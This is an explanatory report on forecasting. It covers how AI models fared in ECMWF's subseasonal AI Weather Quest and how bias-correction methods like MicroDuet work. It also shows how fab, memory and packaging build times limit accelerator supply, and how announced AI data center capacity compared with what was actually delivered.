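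ECMWF closed the first year with a webinar on 24 September. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists presentations from CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, a European team. MicroEnsemble's inclusion suggests that it remained among the stronger teams, although ECMWF also invites teams that use unusual methods or do well with little computing power.

Over the year, more models in the competition scored above the baseline. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that most of the increase came from new models. The number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable. Scores were particularly high during the developing El Niño and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics, as one would expect if skill comes in windows of opportunity. Results from a year with a very strong El Niño may therefore overstate these models' usual skill.

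### Physical models and AI models

The first season's rainfall results show how weak the combined signal is. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) compares MicroDuet with the physical models of six operational centres: ECMWF, NOAA and the weather services of Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan. All six models scored below zero for rainfall, even after standard corrections. Averaging the six models' forecasts gave a score above zero, partly because a larger ensemble has less sampling noise and partly because some of the models' errors cancel. MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, which was twice the average forecast's score at three weeks and three times its score at four.

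Over the first two seasons combined, MicroDuet significantly outperformed ECMWF's physical model for every variable and lead time. The best models that used only AI, or that mixed AI with physical forecasts during training, did so consistently only for rainfall. Talib and colleagues based these tests on 26 weekly scores, which are somewhat weaker evidence than 26 independent cases because neighbouring weeks can share the same ocean or stratospheric conditions.

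ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS, whose MJO and stratospheric forecasts were described earlier, uses AI instead of a physical model. It has about 230 million parameters and was trained to produce a realistic range of outcomes rather than a single best guess. Each layer of the network receives random numbers, which make the runs differ. The competition version was trained only on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and used 200 runs per forecast. To remove biases, the team compared these runs with the model's own forecasts for the same time of year in the previous 20 years.

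From mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026, this version of AIFS-SUBS had about the same average score as ECMWF's physical model. The physical model was better for temperature, AIFS-SUBS was significantly better for rainfall at three weeks, and the two were level for pressure. A single AI run uses about 200 times less energy than a run of the physical model, although its resolution is much coarser. Schloer and colleagues suggest using the saved energy to run ensembles of around 1,000 members.

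### How MicroDuet corrects a forecast

MicroDuet uses a method called probabilistic bias correction. It takes the probabilities implied by an existing ensemble and applies two corrections, each fitted to past forecasts and the weather that followed.

One correction removes average errors. For each place, time of year and category boundary, it compares the model's average past probability with how often the event happened. If the model had given, on average, a 30% chance of a week below some temperature, and only 20% of weeks had been that cold, the correction would subtract ten percentage points from the new forecast. It uses dates from the previous 20 years that fall within two to five weeks of the same time of year, with whichever window width worked best in the last three of those years.

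The other correction, Persistence++, is a linear regression for each place and boundary:

corrected F = b₀ + b₁C + b₂O₁ + b₃O₂ + b₄F

Here F is the model's probability of falling below the boundary and C is how often the weather did so on the same date in the past 20 years. O₁ is 1 if the latest complete week fell below the boundary and 0 otherwise, and O₂ is the same for an earlier week. The regression sets the weights b to minimize past squared errors. The method then averages the two corrected forecasts. Guan and colleagues refit everything each day, using only data that would have been available at the time.

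They tested the method on ECMWF forecasts for 2016–2024. With ECMWF's standard correction, the forecasts scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature and 0.06 to 0.11 for pressure. The new method raised the temperature scores by 26% to 37% and the pressure scores by 16% to 32%. For rainfall, the uncorrected model scored 0.023. The standard correction lowered that score to nearly zero, while the new method tripled the uncorrected score to about 0.07.

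Much of the improvement came from Persistence++, and the other correction added less. On its own, Persistence++ significantly improved on the standard correction for everything except pressure at four weeks. Guan and colleagues attribute this to its use of recent observations, especially for rainfall. But the regression also pulls the forecast towards the long-term average wherever the model has been overconfident, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

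The version that entered the competition also used PoET, a neural network that corrects each run of ECMWF's ensemble. MicroDuet averaged the corrected ECMWF and corrected PoET forecasts for temperature, used the corrected PoET forecasts for pressure, and used the corrected ECMWF forecasts alone for rainfall. The team chose these combinations based on results for 2024.

The method also doubled the average 2025 score of AIFS-SUBS, but only from 0.03 to about 0.06. In CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*, Judah Cohen, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged that accuracy remained modest. The study also highlights a forecast from 20 November 2025 that predicted a mid-December cold spell in the eastern United States, which ECMWF's corrected model missed. A stratospheric warming occurred that November, but a single successful forecast chosen afterwards can't show whether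 the warming made the cold spell predictable.

Some of the temperature skill probably comes from global warming instead of any component that varies from month to month. The category boundaries are based on the previous 20 years, so warm categories now occur more than 20% of the time in many places. Where weekly temperatures average a third of a standard deviation above the old norm, a forecaster could score about 0.06 just by knowing about this shift. Shifts this large are most likely in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from week to week. Warming may help explain why PoET scored 0.16 to 0.19 for temperature in 2024, the warmest year on record at the time.

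### Soil moisture, snow and sea ice

Recent weather can help a forecast partly because its effects remain in the soil, snow and sea ice. After a dry month, the soil has less water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy heats the air. This shortage of moisture can last for one or two months. Snow reflects sunlight and wets the soil as it melts. Sea ice insulates cold air from the warmer ocean, and its effects are strongest near the ice edge.

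In *Contribution of land surface initialization to subseasonal forecast skill*, Randal Koster and colleagues (2010) measured the value of soil moisture by running several forecasting systems twice, once with realistic starting conditions on land and once without. In North America, realistic conditions improved temperature forecasts for up to two months over large areas. Rainfall forecasts improved much less, though the benefit was still detectable after 45 days in some places. Both gains were larger when the soil began unusually wet or dry.

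AIFS-SUBS offers a rough recent test of how much soil moisture, snow cover and sea ice matter, because it includes none of them, while ECMWF's physical model includes all three. It forecasts only the atmosphere, though it tracks the temperature of the land and sea surface. It matches the physical model on average, which suggests that the missing components add little to a global score at three and four weeks, or that the AI model makes up for them in other ways. However, its temperature scores are weaker over land, and in retrospective tests its forecasts of tropical surface temperature were poorer in weeks five and six. Both results would be expected if soil moisture mattered, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question. Schloer and colleagues plan to add land and ocean components, and expect the largest benefits over land and in the tropics.

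### The signal-to-noise paradox

Estimates of predictability that treat one model run as reality, and measure how well other runs predict it, are only as reliable as the model. Over the North Atlantic, the real weather appears to be more predictable than the models imply.

In *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (2018), Adam Scaife and Doug Smith reviewed evidence that the average of many model runs, which is mostly predictable signal, predicts the real North Atlantic Oscillation better than it predicts the oscillation in another run of the same model. The average should predict the other run at least as well, because that run has exactly the same physics as the runs being averaged.

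The usual measure of the discrepancy is

ratio = r / √(variance of the ensemble average / variance of single runs)

where r is the correlation between the ensemble average and the observations. A perfect model with a large ensemble would give a ratio of 1. Suppose the signal makes up 9% of the variance in the model, so the model implies a correlation of √0.09, or 0.3. If the forecasts correlate with reality at 0.6, the ratio is 2, and at least 36% of the real variance was predictable. Scaife and Smith conclude that the models' signals over the Atlantic are too weak by a factor of about two or more. The total variance in the models is often about right, so the fault lies in how they divide it between signal and noise.

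One explanation involves the storms along the jet stream. When the jet shifts north or south, the storms shift too, and they transfer momentum that helps hold the jet in its new position. In *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal-to-noise ratios in climate predictions* (2022), Steven Hardiman and colleagues argue that this feedback is too weak in models. The effect of a push from the tropics or the stratosphere would then fade too soon, so the models would produce the right pattern but make it too weak. The MJO's influence on the North Atlantic is also weak in forecast models, which could add to the problem.

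Chance may account for some of the paradox. With only 20 winters, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, which includes the model's 0.3. Scaife and Smith's case is stronger than any single test because the discrepancy recurs across models, timescales and sources of predictability. But many of those tests cover the same recent winters, so agreement among models doesn't make up for the small number of independent years.

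### How much better could forecasts become?

A weak signal in the models makes large ensembles more valuable. If the signal is 9% of the variance, averaging 20 runs leaves enough noise to reduce the correlation with observations by 18% compared with an unlimited ensemble. With 200 runs, the loss is about 2%. Schloer and colleagues propose very large ensembles that need little computing. These would help most where the paradox is strongest, but they would not restore any signal that the model has lost entirely.

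Because of the paradox, estimates of the ceiling based on model runs could also be too low for the North Atlantic. The difference may be modest for local weather. If the North Atlantic Oscillation accounts for 30% of the variance in winter temperature at some place in northern Europe, raising its predictable share from 9% to 36% raises the predictable share of local temperature from about 3% to 11%. Most of the evidence also concerns averages over whole winters, so it is a poor guide to single weeks.

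MicroDuet's results give a lower bound on how much forecast skill is possible, since a correction can only recover information already present in the forecasts and recent observations. They don't show how much more could be recovered, and some of what MicroDuet recovered was the warming trend. The competition's second year should give a better idea of where the skill comes from. ECMWF (2026) announced that teams will also forecast the phase of the MJO and the number of days with tropical storms, and that the leaderboards will show scores by region. Researchers can then check whether the entries that predict the MJO best also do better on rainfall and temperature.

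## Chip and memory factories: what a multi-year build time reveals about accelerator supply

Accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, come from factories that take roughly three to five years to build and bring up to full output. Weather forecasters can see signs of an El Niño months ahead in the heat stored in the Pacific, and AI forecasters might get years of warning about accelerator supply from factories under construction. AI forecasters can use these factories to estimate roughly how many accelerators companies could make until about 2028, but poor yields, weak demand or a government order can keep output below that capacity.

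### The parts of an accelerator

Logic chips do the calculating. Factories called fabs print them on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic chips and feeds them data. It is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix of South Korea had 58% of HBM sales in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Advanced packaging joins logic and memory on a shared, densely wired base. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS.

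An accelerator needs all three, so the scarcest one sets the total:

accelerators per year = smallest of (logic supply, memory supply, packaging supply)

Supply here means the number of accelerators each input could equip. The scarcest input can change within months. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company's wafers were the bottleneck, ahead of electricity (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). On the July call, he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (TSMC, 2026). That same month, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the memory industry's worst year ever for supply (TechCentral, *More bad news for memory prices*, 2026).

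### From bare ground to full output

A new fab starts with land and permits. Builders put up the shell and fit out the clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Engineers then install the manufacturing machines, known as tools, and run test wafers until enough chips work and customers approve them, a stage called qualification. Volume production follows, but output keeps climbing for a year or more. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said construction takes two to three years and reaching full output takes another one to two.

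TSMC's first two plants in Arizona show how the stages play out.

| Stage | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces the plant | May 2020 | by December 2022 |
| Construction under way | June 2021 | December 2022 |
| Steel frame complete | before December 2022 | February 2024 |
| Tools arrive | December 2022 | 2026 |
| Volume production | late 2024 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) |

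TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second should take nearly five. Tools began to arrive at the second plant about two years after its frame was finished. Tools make up most of a fab's cost, so their delivery is a better guide to future output than a finished shell. The dates come from TSMC (2020), TSMC (2022), a Reuters report in SCMP, GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024), TSMC's 2026 calls and Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

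Memory takes at least as long. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March that securing additional wafers takes at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). But some capacity should arrive much sooner. SK Hynix's huge new site in South Korea should start production in February 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Samsung and Micron each have a plant due in 2028.

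Packaging plants can be faster to build. SK Hynix planned to start building one in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027. Its Indiana plant will take longer. The company broke ground in August 2026 and expects to open the clean room in October 2028 and reach volume production in the third quarter of 2029. The Indiana plant will stack and connect memory chips but won't make wafers, so it can't relieve a wafer shortage.

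The location of factories can also affect accelerator supply. When TSMC was negotiating to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, CoWoS packaging existed only in Taiwan, so the chips would have had to be shipped there, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant in Arizona.

### A ceiling without a floor

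A plant that nobody has started building cannot deliver chips next year, however much customers offer to pay. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026. Wei said this spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because the company was building for 2028 and 2029.

The same reasoning helps in judging ambitious plans. Elon Musk hopes that Terafab, a chip factory he is developing with Tesla and SpaceX, will make a test chip by mid-2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he has acknowledged that this schedule is very uncertain. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. Musk announced Terafab in 2026, so at the same pace it would reach volume production around 2030.

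However, the ceiling is less firm than it appears from Wei's figures, because companies can start work on a plant before announcing it. In April 2026 TSMC announced a new fab in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, an advanced type used in accelerators, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. In October it added another in the same city for the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026). Both dates are less than two years after the announcement. TSMC had probably already begun work or repurposed other buildings. Outsiders who count only announced plants will therefore sometimes set the ceiling too low.

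No comparable limit keeps output from falling. When an analyst asked for the schedule of TSMC's additional $100 billion investment in Arizona, Wei said it would depend on the market. The market analyst Zavier Wong warned in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the largest buyers or AI laboratories slowed down.

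Wei also doubts his customers' forecasts. He believes each customer tries to tell him the truth about how many chips it needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may be planning to win the same business, for example, and they can't all succeed.

Suppose demand for accelerators in some future year is equally likely to be 4, 6, 8 or 10 million. The average is 7 million, with a standard deviation of 2.2 million. If factories can make only 6 million, sales will be 4 million in one case and 6 million in the other three, and the standard deviation falls to 0.9 million. If factories can make 12 million, they can meet demand in every case, and the standard deviation stays at 2.2 million. Capacity largely determines sales only during a shortage, so a shortage is the industry's window of opportunity for forecasting.

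### From wafers to accelerators

Converting factory capacity into a number of accelerators requires several assumptions. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona plants would together make over 600,000 wafers a year when complete. The figures in the table are for an assumed accelerator with two logic chips of 800 square millimetres each. The number of chips that fit on a wafer of diameter d is roughly πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where A is the chip's area and the second term allows for waste at the edge.

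| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | TSMC's figure for both plants | 600,000 |
| Wafers for accelerators | half of the total | 300,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 800 mm² each | 64 |
| Usable chips per wafer | 60% | 38.4 |
| Accelerators per wafer | two chips each | 19.2 |
| Accelerators before packaging | | 5.76 million |
| Finished accelerators | 98% survive packaging | 5.6 million |

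Only the wafer total and the packaging yield come from TSMC. United Daily News' *台積電法說四大焦點* (2026) gives a yield above 98% for CoWoS packages 5.5 times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. That area is 858 square millimetres, so nine of these packages fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Packaging all these accelerators would take 640,000 wafers a year, or about 53,000 a month.

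The memory requirement is larger. If each accelerator has eight stacks of twelve memory chips, the total is 553 million chips. At 120 square millimetres per chip, with 60% surviving manufacture and stacking, a wafer supplies about 317 usable chips. The accelerators would need about 1.7 million memory wafers a year, nearly six times the number of logic wafers. If memory makers can supply only half of the 5.6 million accelerators for which there is enough logic, the other half can't be built.

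The result is also sensitive to figures that companies rarely publish. If the logic yield is between 40% and 80%, and accelerators get between 30% and 70% of the wafers, the result ranges from 2.3 to 10.5 million accelerators, so a forecaster who knows the exact number of wafers can still be wrong by a factor of two.

Accelerators are also getting larger. For 2028, TSMC plans packages with 14 times the exposure area and up to 20 memory stacks. Only about three would fit on a wafer, but each would do far more calculation. Forecasters of computing capacity therefore have to track the performance of each accelerator as well as the number sold.

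### How well the industry has forecast itself

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the chip industry's sales figures, publishes a forecast of the next year's sales each autumn. The table compares these forecasts with a baseline that assumes sales will grow at the same rate as the year before.

| Year | WSTS forecast | Baseline | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −4% | +3% | −8% |
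| 2024 | +13% | −8% | +19% |
| 2025 | +11% | +19% | +26% |

WSTS's forecasts missed by about 8 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 15. The whole advantage came from 2023 and 2024, when WSTS correctly forecast that the market would fall and then recover. In 2025, when the boom continued, the baseline was more accurate.

TSMC's forecast for 2026 followed the same pattern. In January the company expected sales to grow by close to 30% in dollar terms, after growing 35.9% in 2025. It raised the forecast in April, July and October, when it reached 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If that proves right, the January forecast was 14 points too low, while the baseline of repeating 2025's growth was only 8 points too low. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that industry forecasts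 are most useful when the market turns and too cautious during a boom.

These are also forecasts of revenue, so they include price changes. One analyst estimated that TSMC's average wafer price rose by about 20% in 2025, partly because customers were moving to more expensive types of chip. If the average price rose by the same percentage in 2026, 44% more revenue would mean only 20% more wafers.

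Longer forecasts are harder to judge. TSMC said in 2021 that it would invest $100 billion over three years, and its later accounts imply that it invested about $96 billion. Its forecast was far closer than one that assumed spending would stay at the 2020 level of about $17 billion a year. But TSMC was forecasting its own decisions, whereas its sales depend on other people's decisions. Its current long-range sales forecast already looks too low. In January it predicted average growth of about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. After 44% growth in 2026, it would need only about 16% a year to meet that forecast. No three-year sales forecast made during the current boom has yet reached its end date, so there is no good evidence that such forecasts beat a simple trend.

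Opening dates have been more reliable than sales forecasts, though still imperfect. TSMC promised production at its first Arizona plant in 2024, postponed it to the first half of 2025, and then started in the last quarter of 2024. It first promised 2026 for the second plant, but NIST, the agency behind the US chip subsidies, later gave 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

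Intel broke ground on two Arizona fabs in September 2021 and promised production in 2024 (City of Chandler, *Intel breaks ground on two new semiconductor factories*, 2021). Its newest chips entered mass production in Arizona only around October 2025 (SemiWiki, *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*). Of the three Arizona projects, one met its original date and two ran about a year late. Plants in Taiwan or South Korea may do better.

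### Will memory stay short until 2030?

On 27 August 2026 Kwak told reporters that he expected the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, with a better balance after that, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. In July he had said that demand would exceed SK Hynix's capacity even beyond 2030. The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The bank UBS has made a more cautious forecast, that DRAM will remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028.

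SK Hynix stands to gain from this forecast, because customers who fear a shortage will pay more and order earlier. Its contracts are better evidence. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). This shows that customers expect tight supply in those two years, but it is only weak evidence about 2030.

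Build times limit how fast supply can grow, but the length of a shortage also depends on demand, and modest differences in demand growth can change it by years. In March Chey put wafer supply more than 20% below demand. The South Korean government plans to double the country's memory capacity within five years, which is about 15% a year. Suppose that world supply grows at that rate from 80% of demand. If demand grows by 5% a year, the shortage ends in about two and a half years, in 2028. If demand grows by 10%, the shortage lasts five years, into the next decade. If demand grows by 15% or more, the shortage never ends.

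Kwak argues that demand has become easier to predict. Memory makers used to sell standard products and went through repeated booms and busts. They now design many chips with particular customers, which may give them earlier notice of a downturn but can't prevent customers from needing less memory than they expected.

### What can change supply within months

Companies can get more out of factories they already have. TSMC is converting tools from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, and it plans to close two old fabs and use the space for advanced work. It can also change which chips a plant will make while the plant is being built. TSMC originally meant its second Japanese fab for 6- and 7-nanometre chips but now plans to equip it for 3-nanometre ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

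Memory makers have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which raises accelerator supply but leaves less memory for other products. The research firm Gartner predicted in February that higher memory prices would help cut PC shipments by 10.4% and smartphone shipments by 8.4% in 2026. Converting production lines can raise the limit on accelerator output well before a new factory opens, but it gets harder as fewer lines remain to convert.

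Stockpiles offer a smaller cushion. TSMC held 74 days of inventory at the end of 2025, but that included unfinished wafers, so only part of it was ready to ship. Stocks can also build up at data centers if accelerators arrive before there is electricity to run them. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers to avoid this.

Export controls can act faster than any of these. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. A ban on chip sales cuts supply in the target country almost at once, but it leaves the world's factories intact, so other buyers may get more. Banning sales of chipmaking tools takes longer to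 affect supply because it blocks future capacity.

Chinese export restrictions can also reduce supply, and TSMC has begun exploring tools that use fewer rare-earth components in case such restrictions disrupt deliveries. Energy is another risk. In April, during a conflict in the Middle East, Taiwan's government had secured liquefied natural gas through at least May. Because so much advanced production is in Taiwan, a long interruption there would cut world supply far below the ceiling, and forecasters could not predict it by counting factories.

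### Factories as a slow component

Forecasters know less about the present state of the factories than about the present state of the Pacific. They can follow construction, and TSMC reports its investment every quarter, but yields and customers' shares of capacity are mostly secret. Much of the public information also comes from companies with something to sell.

A working fab can run for decades, and the opening dates of new ones have usually moved by only about a year, so the supply outlook for the next two years is fairly clear. Companies can still decide not to build most of the factories that matter beyond three or four years.

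Factory capacity strongly influences accelerator sales only while demand exceeds supply, and in October 2026 Wei said that demand was still far above what TSMC could supply. If demand fell below capacity, knowing the capacity would help much less in forecasting sales, just as conditions in the tropical Pacific help little in forecasting winter rainfall in a year without El Niño or La Niña.

It is still uncertain whether forecasts based on factory data are more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Industry forecasts were more accurate than extrapolation in 2023 and 2024, but largely because forecasters anticipated changes in demand, which can't be seen in factory data. Factory data are most likely to help when a trend requires more chips than existing and planned plants could make, because a forecaster can then reject the trend without predicting demand.

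## Data centers and power: how well announced capacity forecasts delivered capacity

Accelerators can't run until there is a data center to house, cool and power them. Large AI data centers take roughly one to three and a half years to build, and satellites can photograph most of the work, so outsiders can see new capacity coming. Opening dates are harder to forecast. In late 2025, five large sites seemed likely to reach one gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, by July 2026. The typical delay was about four months, and one of the five may have stopped slightly short of one gigawatt.

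### From bare land to working accelerators

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of electricity, either a grid connection or an on-site power plant. Builders then clear the ground and put up the shell, and engineers install electrical and cooling equipment, racks of accelerators, and the network that joins them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites, normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to the first working computers. Large sites open one building at a time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt.

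Getting electricity now tends to be the slowest part of building a data center. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Developers can build their own gas plants, but the wait for the most common type of large turbine has also reached seven years. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, bought turbines derived from jet engines instead. Other developers did the same, and the wait for those turbines grew too.

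Meta houses many of the accelerators at Prometheus, its Ohio site, in weatherproof tents, which go up much faster than ordinary buildings. Twelve tents in the northern part looked finished by the end of August 2026 but had no power, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. A new gas plant was due to power six of them in November. The other six may have to wait until mid-2028, although Epoch AI calls that date conservative.

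Waiting for the grid can be faster than building a power plant. Amazon's grid-connected site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Cleanview also cites a report that problems with power and cooling took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

### Converting megawatts to accelerators

A data center's capacity in megawatts can mean IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. An announcement of "one gigawatt" may refer to either.

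IT power = number of accelerators × server power per accelerator × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about a site.

A SpaceX filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators and 210 megawatts for the first cluster at Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI takes the 210 megawatts to be server power.

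| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per accelerator | 210 MW ÷ 110,000 | 1.9 kW |
| IT power | 210 MW × 1.14 | 239 MW |
| Facility power | 239 MW × 1.4 | 335 MW |
| Facility power per accelerator | 335 MW ÷ 110,000 | 3.0 kW |
| Accelerators per gigawatt of facility power | 1 GW ÷ 3.0 kW | about 330,000 |

Each of these accelerators can do about 2.5 times as much calculation as an Nvidia H100, an older chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit, so a gigawatt supports the equivalent of about 830,000 H100s. The number per gigawatt depends heavily on the chip. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power in October 2026 and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Colossus 2 had less power in June, 946 megawatts, but the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

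### How Epoch AI tracks construction

Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers count the cooling units and their fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. This gives an estimate of IT power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Where the researchers know the number and type of accelerators, they instead use the conversion above, which is more reliable. Building and air-quality permits show what the developer plans to add.

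Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts could easily have anything from about 700 to 1,400. For Abilene, six sources gave facility power of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its worst published mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Epoch AI recognised that this was unrealistic for the building's size. Its database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

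Satellite images show when a building looks finished more clearly than when its accelerators start running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were running, with 600 megawatts of facility power. Five days later Oracle, which owns the accelerators there, reported that 200 megawatts were operational, and the next day Epoch AI halved its estimate. Epoch AI later made the opposite error. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings, but *AI data centers updates* shows that Epoch AI's database didn't reflect this until 28 October.

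### Colossus 2 and Abilene

The table gives the IT power at each stage, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Milestone | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First accelerators fully running | October 2025 (239 MW) | September 2025 (103 MW) |
| More than 400 MW | April 2026 (490 MW) | May 2026 (412 MW) |
| More than 800 MW | June 2026 (946 MW) | November 2026 (824 MW) |
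| Time from land clearing to more than 800 MW | 15.5 months | 29 months |

Colossus 2 was built faster partly because xAI already had a building on the site. The company powered it with gas turbines installed just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected quicker approval there. It then added cooling equipment and accelerators in large blocks, and doubled the site's capacity twice between January and June 2026. Epoch AI's ranking still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, and a later update of its overview raises that to 1,246.

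Abilene is a more conventional build, with eight nearly identical buildings on cleared land. Work began almost eight months before President Trump and OpenAI announced the larger Stargate programme in January 2025, and part of the substation dates from 2022. A forecaster who measured the build time from the announcement would have underestimated it.

Crusoe finished the first two buildings about a year after vertical construction began, but the next two fell behind schedule. Their permits gave a completion date of March 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the start of operation is 23 May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reports that they were not yet online in June.

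The November date for the last two buildings is also uncertain. Epoch AI saw that the eighth building looked in March much as the third had the previous September, and assumed it would also open seven months later, in early November. But Epoch AI later estimated that the third building took nearly eight months, which would put the eighth at about 20 November. By late November, Oracle had not confirmed that either of the last two buildings was running, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

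### Forecast dates and actual dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month each of five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with later estimates, converted to facility power using the PUE values above or, for Abilene, 147 megawatts per building. The dates for New Carlisle come from Cleanview. Those for Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft's site in Georgia, come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

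| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Capacity in that month | Month it passed 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | at least 0.5 GW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 0.3 GW | by June 2026 | up to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.4 GW | did not (0.8 GW in June 2026) | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.4 GW | July 2027 (projected) | 14 months |
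| Abilene | July 2026 | 0.6 GW | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |

The median delay is four months, which is large for forecasts made only two to eight months ahead. Fairwater Atlanta may not have fallen short. Epoch AI had called it borderline, and the difference between 0.8 and 1 gigawatt is within the normal error of its estimates.

The combined forecast was more accurate than most of the individual ones. Excluding New Carlisle, for which the record is less complete, the other four sites were forecast to have a total of at least 4 gigawatts by the end of July. They had about 3.1. The shortfall would have been larger, but Colossus 2 was above one gigawatt by then and partly made up for shortfalls at the other sites. The four sites had 4.5 gigawatts by about the end of November.

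Companies have a mixed record of meeting their own targets. OpenAI and Oracle planned to complete Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, and they probably have. xAI projected that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt in 12 months, and it took at most 15.5. Meta promised a gigawatt at Prometheus in 2026, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*, but will probably be at least half a year late. If Meta meant IT power, the delay is about a year longer.

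Larger changes can happen before construction starts. Oracle planned in 2025 to add 600 megawatts at Abilene, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. OpenAI later dropped the expansion, and Microsoft arranged with Crusoe to use 900 megawatts next door. A forecast based on that plan would have overestimated OpenAI's capacity and underestimated total construction in Abilene.

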